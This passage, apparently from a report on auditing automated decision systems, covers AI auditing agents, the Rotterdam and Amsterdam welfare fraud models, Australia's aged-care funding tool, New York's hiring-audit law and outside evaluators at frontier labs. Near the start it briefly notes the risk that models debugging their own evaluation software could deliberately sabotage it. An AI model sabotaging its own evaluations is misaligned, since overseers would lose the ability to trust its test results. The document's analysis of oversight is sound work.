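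The debates between language-model agents give some indirect evidence, since teams whose agents all used the same model recovered less well from errors. None of the auditing experiments above measured how many faults an auditor misses because it shares them. *AuditBench* would be a good place to start, because researchers could give its 56 models to auditing agents from several companies and compare which ones each agent missed.

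An audited model may have helped build the test used to audit it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the software for the models' own evaluations. The paper focuses on the risk of deliberate sabotage, but an accidental error in that software could do the same damage.

An AI auditor from another company probably shares fewer errors with the system it audits. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their safety tests on each other's public models, and Anthropic said that OpenAI's results had taught it about limitations in its own models. But companies train their models on much of the same public text, so an auditor from another company isn't necessarily independent.

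A different auditor would also miss the housing agency's tax error if the decision records lacked the original figures. Before relying on an auditing agent, the agency could copy its system, change one field in the copy from monthly to yearly figures, and see whether the agent finds the change. It should also give the agent an unaltered copy and count how many faults the agent reports in it.

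## What audits of deployed systems have found and what the law requires

Most of the auditing agents described so far worked on models that researchers had altered as a test. Journalists have done some of the most detailed audits of systems that affect people's benefits. One of these audits examined a welfare model in Rotterdam that closely resembles the housing agency's.

### Rotterdam's 500 trees

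Rotterdam investigates some of its about 30,000 welfare recipients every year. From 2017 to 2021, officials chose many of the people to investigate using a model that the city had built with the consultancy Accenture. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras et al., 2023) explains how the newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the model. Lighthouse Reports published the results with the magazine WIRED.

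The model used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, to calculate a score between 0 and 1. It was a boosted ensemble of 500 decision trees with up to nine conditions each, for a maximum of 4,500. The city ranked everyone by score and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Some only had to send in bank statements, while others had investigators in their homes, reportedly going through the laundry and counting toothbrushes.

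The journalists asked dozens of cities for material on such systems, and Rotterdam released the most. Over almost two years it released the source code, the list of inputs, its own evaluations, a handbook for its data scientists and finally the model. It refused to release the training data and sent charts instead, but the file with the charts also contained the actual records, without names or postcodes. The city later said this should not have happened. Feathers (2023) notes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are less forthcoming.

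Braun and colleagues tested each of the 315 inputs in two ways. First they scored the real records and compared how many people in each group landed in the top 10%. This can show that the model flags women more often, but not whether it does so because they are women. For the second test they made two copies of the records, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and left everything else as it was. They also changed several facts at once. These are some of the results:

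| Who was more likely to get a flag | Compared with | Records | How much more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with money problems | people without | real | more than 2 times |
| People who had not passed the Dutch language requirement | people who had | real | almost 2 times |
| People with poor Dutch | people with good Dutch | altered | 2.2 times |
| Women | men | altered | 1.25 times |
| Mothers with money problems | men with the opposite characteristics | altered | almost 3 times |
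| Migrant mothers | single Dutch men | altered | more than 5 times |

The two tests can give different answers. In the real records, women's scores were on average 0.01 higher than men's. When Braun and colleagues changed only gender, the gap was almost 0.02. The gap in the real records was smaller because other characteristics more common among women lowered their scores. Comparing only the averages would have underestimated the effect of gender by about half.

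This was mostly black-box testing, since the journalists didn't have to read any of the 500 trees. With the model and the records, they could run as many tests as they liked and start from real people instead of invented ones. They still couldn't try every combination of 315 inputs, so they chose which ones to test using the single-input results and interviews with people the city had investigated.

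### What the city had missed

Rotterdam had measured how well its model predicted fraud and found that it did only 50% better than choosing people at random. Random checks had found some irregularity in about 21% of recipients, so if the 50% refers to successful investigations, checks on people the model selected would have found one in about 32%.

The city had also written a program to test whether the model flagged people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status too often. The handbook for data scientists doesn't mention it, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it. Officials say that other internal tests later uncovered similar biases, and that they changed the selection of inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021. According to WIRED's article, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, outside auditors backed by the government had also found that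 people couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data could lead to biased results.

The training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample of that size would have had about 880, a flaw that somebody could have found by counting. Age was by far the model's most important input, and younger people got higher scores, but the model had learned how to treat young people from very few of them. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in a chapter of *Governing the Digital Society*, argue that the city could have discovered the model's biases before using it by examining the categories the model relied on.

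The journalists' audit was also incomplete, because the city would not say which people in the data had broken the rules. Braun and colleagues could therefore show that the model flagged some groups more often, but not that it was wrong about them more often. Some of their altered profiles may also have been implausible, such as a woman over 60 with a small child. Tests on artificial data gave mostly similar results.

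### Amsterdam's fifteen inputs

In January 2023, before publishing the Rotterdam results, Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for material on a similar project, and the city agreed at once. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025) presents the technical results of its investigation with *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find more real problems among them, and treat vulnerable groups fairly.

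Its model, Smart Check, was an Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model that people can read as a set of curves. It used 15 inputs, none of which explicitly stated gender or ethnic background, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city brought in academics and consultants. It also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

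The city then had to decide what fairness meant. These are the results of its first model for applicants with and without Dutch citizenship:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrongly flagged people, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged people, as a share of those whose applications were in order | 43.9% | 25.9% |

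The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the second measure and non-Dutch applicants worse by the other three. The measures give different results because the groups differ in the share of applications that deserved an investigation, which the figures imply was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. With such a difference, a change that narrows the gap on one measure will widen it on another. The shares depend on caseworkers' judgement, which the city admitted was subjective.

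Amsterdam chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be investigated needlessly, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western nationality.

To correct this, the city changed how much weight each past case had in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved an investigation and more to those whose applications had been in order, and it did the opposite for Western applicants. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but the model's bias against full-time parents got worse.

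The corrected model then screened every incoming application for about three months in 2023. (The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the Dutch Algorithm Register.) This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. In November the city announced that it would drop the system.

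The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half the cases in its training data had deserved an investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have solved this problem. Lighthouse Reports found no equally simple explanation for the reversed bias.

### What access and preparation achieved

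In Rotterdam the journalists had the model and the records, but they couldn't count wrong flags because they didn't have the outcomes. Amsterdam could not legally share its records, so the journalists designed tests, the city ran them on its own computers, and the journalists received only totals for each group. Outcomes were available this time, so they could count wrong flags.

The arrangement also meant trusting the city, which could have changed the numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of that, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Such an arrangement could still suit many public agencies, because it gives an auditor the outcomes without disclosing anyone's file.

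Amsterdam's model was unfair despite the city's preparation, but because of that preparation the city knew which errors to count and stopped after one pilot, whereas Rotterdam had used its model for four years. Choosing a readable model didn't prevent the failure either, because an official could have studied all its curves before the pilot without foreseeing whom it would wrongly flag. That depended on who applied that summer and on their circumstances. The city's best safeguard was probably a pilot with a fixed end and a real possibility of cancellation.

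Amsterdam's old process was biased too, because caseworkers had wrongly investigated women more often than men. The city knew this only because it had tested their decisions alongside the model's. Few offices run such tests, so a biased model may be replacing a process whose own bias nobody has measured.

### A tool that assessors could not overrule

Since November 2025, trained assessors have used the Integrated Assessment Tool to assess the needs of older Australians who want government-funded care at home. The assessor asks about the person's health and circumstances and enters the answers. One algorithm then assigns a level of funding and another rates how urgent the case is. The Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system* describes the tool as using a rules-based algorithm to classify people.

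The assessor can't change the result. Liao, writing for an aged-care guide, reports that early guidance said assessors would be able to override it, but the department removed that power before the launch. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, senators learned at a hearing that officials had decided against the override before the 2024–25 budget.

Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* (2026) reports that the eight levels run from 10,731 to 78,106 Australian dollars a year, and that an error of one level costs between 5,300 and 20,000 dollars. The tool combines 11 tests, and their errors add up, as with the ten steps described earlier. The article also notes that the government has published no evidence comparing the tool's levels with the care people turned out to need. The tool's designers relied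 on experts' estimates instead.

iTnews reports that by mid-2026 people had asked the department to review 834 of the tool's decisions. This number is a poor measure of errors, because people who don't know how the tool reached their level can't easily tell whether to object.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his findings on 26 October 2026. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as saying that a reasonable person would lack confidence in the system's fairness and consistency. He also found that the department had not understood key parts of the legal framework it had created.

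EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) adds that the department had failed to carry out two recommendations from the inquiry into Robodebt, an earlier system that miscalculated welfare debts. One was to publish the rules and explain decisions in plain language, and the other was to have a body audit automated decisions. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

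In its defence, the department cited 22,000 trials of the tool's questions and more than 200,000 completed assessments. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. His inquiry was a review of procedure, much like the one Cobbe, Lee and Singh had in mind. He found serious faults without testing whether the tool's results were clinically right or estimating how often they were wrong.

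He recommended changing the law so that officials can replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The government has only noted this recommendation. It expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and to publish an independent review of the tool in the first half of that year.

Parliament has not settled the matter either. On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, according to Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026), a statement by one of the bill's sponsors. The governing Labor party has a majority in the House of Representatives, and Aged Care Insite reported in August that the party had moved to shut down debate. In November a Senate committee repeated the call to restore the override. Its interim report, which HeadTopics' *Senate Report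 Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* summarises, made 19 recommendations.

The apartment experiments are a reason to be careful with overrides, since people often made good estimates worse. But an aged-care assessor has talked to the person and may know things that the questions don't cover. Overrides would also produce evidence. If assessors kept raising the level for people with the same illness, the department would know which rule to examine. At the moment, it has to wait for those people to complain.

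### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, requires audits of automated tools for hiring and promotion. The requirement applies to the whole class of systems, whereas an ombudsman or a journalist chooses which system to investigate.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three duties. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio:

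impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group with the highest rate

If a tool selects 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, sent 155 student investigators to check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because some may use no such tool and others may have decided that theirs isn't covered. An outsider can't distinguish these employers from those ignoring the law.

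The city's inspectors had the same difficulty. New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of their work in December 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's department had found a problem at one of 32 companies. The comptroller's staff found 17 instances of possible non-compliance at the same companies. DiNapoli explained in his newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI.

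A later state audit of the city government's use of AI found that the city relies on its agencies to report which tools they have (City & State, August 2026). A spokesperson replied that the city's latest annual report had listed a record number of tools. That may mean agencies are becoming more open, or just that they use more AI.

### How a system falls outside an audit

Local Law 144 applies only to a tool that substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

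Suppose a firm gives a résumé score 30% of the weight, an interview 35% and experience 35%. Because the score has the least weight, the firm could argue that it needs no audit, even if the score often determines who gets the job because most candidates do about equally well in the interview. The firm itself decides whether it needs an audit, and applicants never see the weights. The housing agency could make a similar argument, that its caseworkers consider the risk score along with everything else in the file.

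An audit can also miss unfairness because of how the auditor groups the data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for an example that appears to merge data from different jobs and even different employers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The tool selects 60 men and 20 women for the first, and 20 men and 60 women for the second. The impact ratio within each job is 0.33. Across both jobs, the tool selects 80 men and 80 women, so the ratio is a perfect 1.

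The law requires auditors to check for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, count this choice of groups among the law's weaknesses, along with its metrics and the reliability of the data. They built software to automate these audits, so they know the procedure well, but they also have an interest in a law that requires more auditing.

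The EU's AI Act also has limits. The recital that may exempt the housing agency's matching program, because people wrote its rules, might also have exempted the Australian tool, even though that tool determines how much care people get. That would depend on how the tool's designers arrived at its rules. The Act also exempts some systems in otherwise high-risk fields if they perform only a narrow procedural task and don't profile people. But a wrong tax figure does the applicant the same harm whether or not the program that produced it counts as AI.

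### Duties that are still to come

The EU's duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

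| Law | What it covers | Who checks | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | hiring and promotion tools in New York City | an independent auditor, every year | July 2023 |
| EU AI Act | systems listed by use, including many for benefits, credit and hiring | usually the provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act | AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | whoever checks the product under existing safety law | 2 August 2028 |
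| Illinois SB 315 | large frontier developers | an independent auditor, every year | 2028 |

For most systems in the second row, the provider checks its own documentation and quality controls against the Act's requirements, and no outsider has to confirm the result. The authorities can ask for the documentation later. Before public bodies first use a system, they must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Under this rule, Rotterdam would have had to assess its model, and someone might then have run the bias-detection program the city had already written.

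High-risk systems must also be listed in a register. This might have helped the journalists, who spent months finding out what Rotterdam was using. But a register entry does not give an auditor the model or the outcomes.

The Illinois law requires more independence but applies to far fewer organisations. It won't cover a welfare office with 500 decision trees, or the consultancy that built them. A large developer of language models could therefore have an outside auditor every year while a benefit agency that uses its model has none. No one would then be responsible for looking for faults that arise where the agency connects the model to its own data.

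### Evaluators inside the companies

Two frontier developers have given outside evaluators access before any law required it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

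Anthropic lets METR's staff publish reports that it cannot veto, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's four assessors also publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR seems to have more freedom at Anthropic under these terms, since an agreed scope can keep an assessor from examining anything nobody thought to include. OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage of using several groups with different methods, which may not all miss the same faults. In both cases, readers of the final report have to trust that the redactions were made to protect secrets and not to hide unfavorable findings.

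Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Unlike a bank, which can't send its examiners away, Anthropic invited METR and could presumably withdraw the invitation after an embarrassing report. It would have to do so in public, which may offer some protection.

### Audit-washing

Critics call it audit-washing when an audit makes a system look trustworthy without examining what could be wrong with it. Green made the same complaint about human supervisors, whose signatures can make a bad algorithm look acceptable.

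Much in Local Law 144 supports the critics. An employer can choose and pay its auditor, who may pool the data until a bias no longer shows. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore examine the same tool, reach opposite conclusions and both comply with the law.

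But a bigger problem in New York than empty audits was that most of the 391 employers had published no audit, so they could not have used one to deflect scrutiny. The charge of audit-washing depends on whether a published audit makes applicants or officials less watchful, and none of the studies of the law measured that.

The best argument for imperfect audits is that a fault can last a long time when nobody is checking for it. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* describes an Australian system that cancelled people's benefits when they failed to complete required activities. In 2022 a change in the law gave officials discretion over each cancellation. Nobody added this step to the software, in part because the people who drafted the law were wrongly assumed to know how the software worked. The system kept cancelling payments automatically, without the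 decisions by officials that the law now required.

This continued from April 2022 until September 2023, when outside lawyers noticed it while advising the department on something else. The department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations. As with the housing agency's tax data, the fault came from a change elsewhere. Even a crude yearly audit, in which an auditor picked twenty cancellations and checked which official had decided each one, would have exposed the fault without access to the code or a theory of fairness.

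It would, however, have needed someone free to ask that question. The journalists in Rotterdam and the comptroller's staff in New York chose their own questions, and both found faults that the responsible officials had overlooked or left untested. An auditor whose client sets the scope may never look for such faults. If the housing agency asks her only to compare held payments by sex and race, she could truthfully report no difference, even in a month when the agency wrongly stopped payments to hundreds of seasonal workers.
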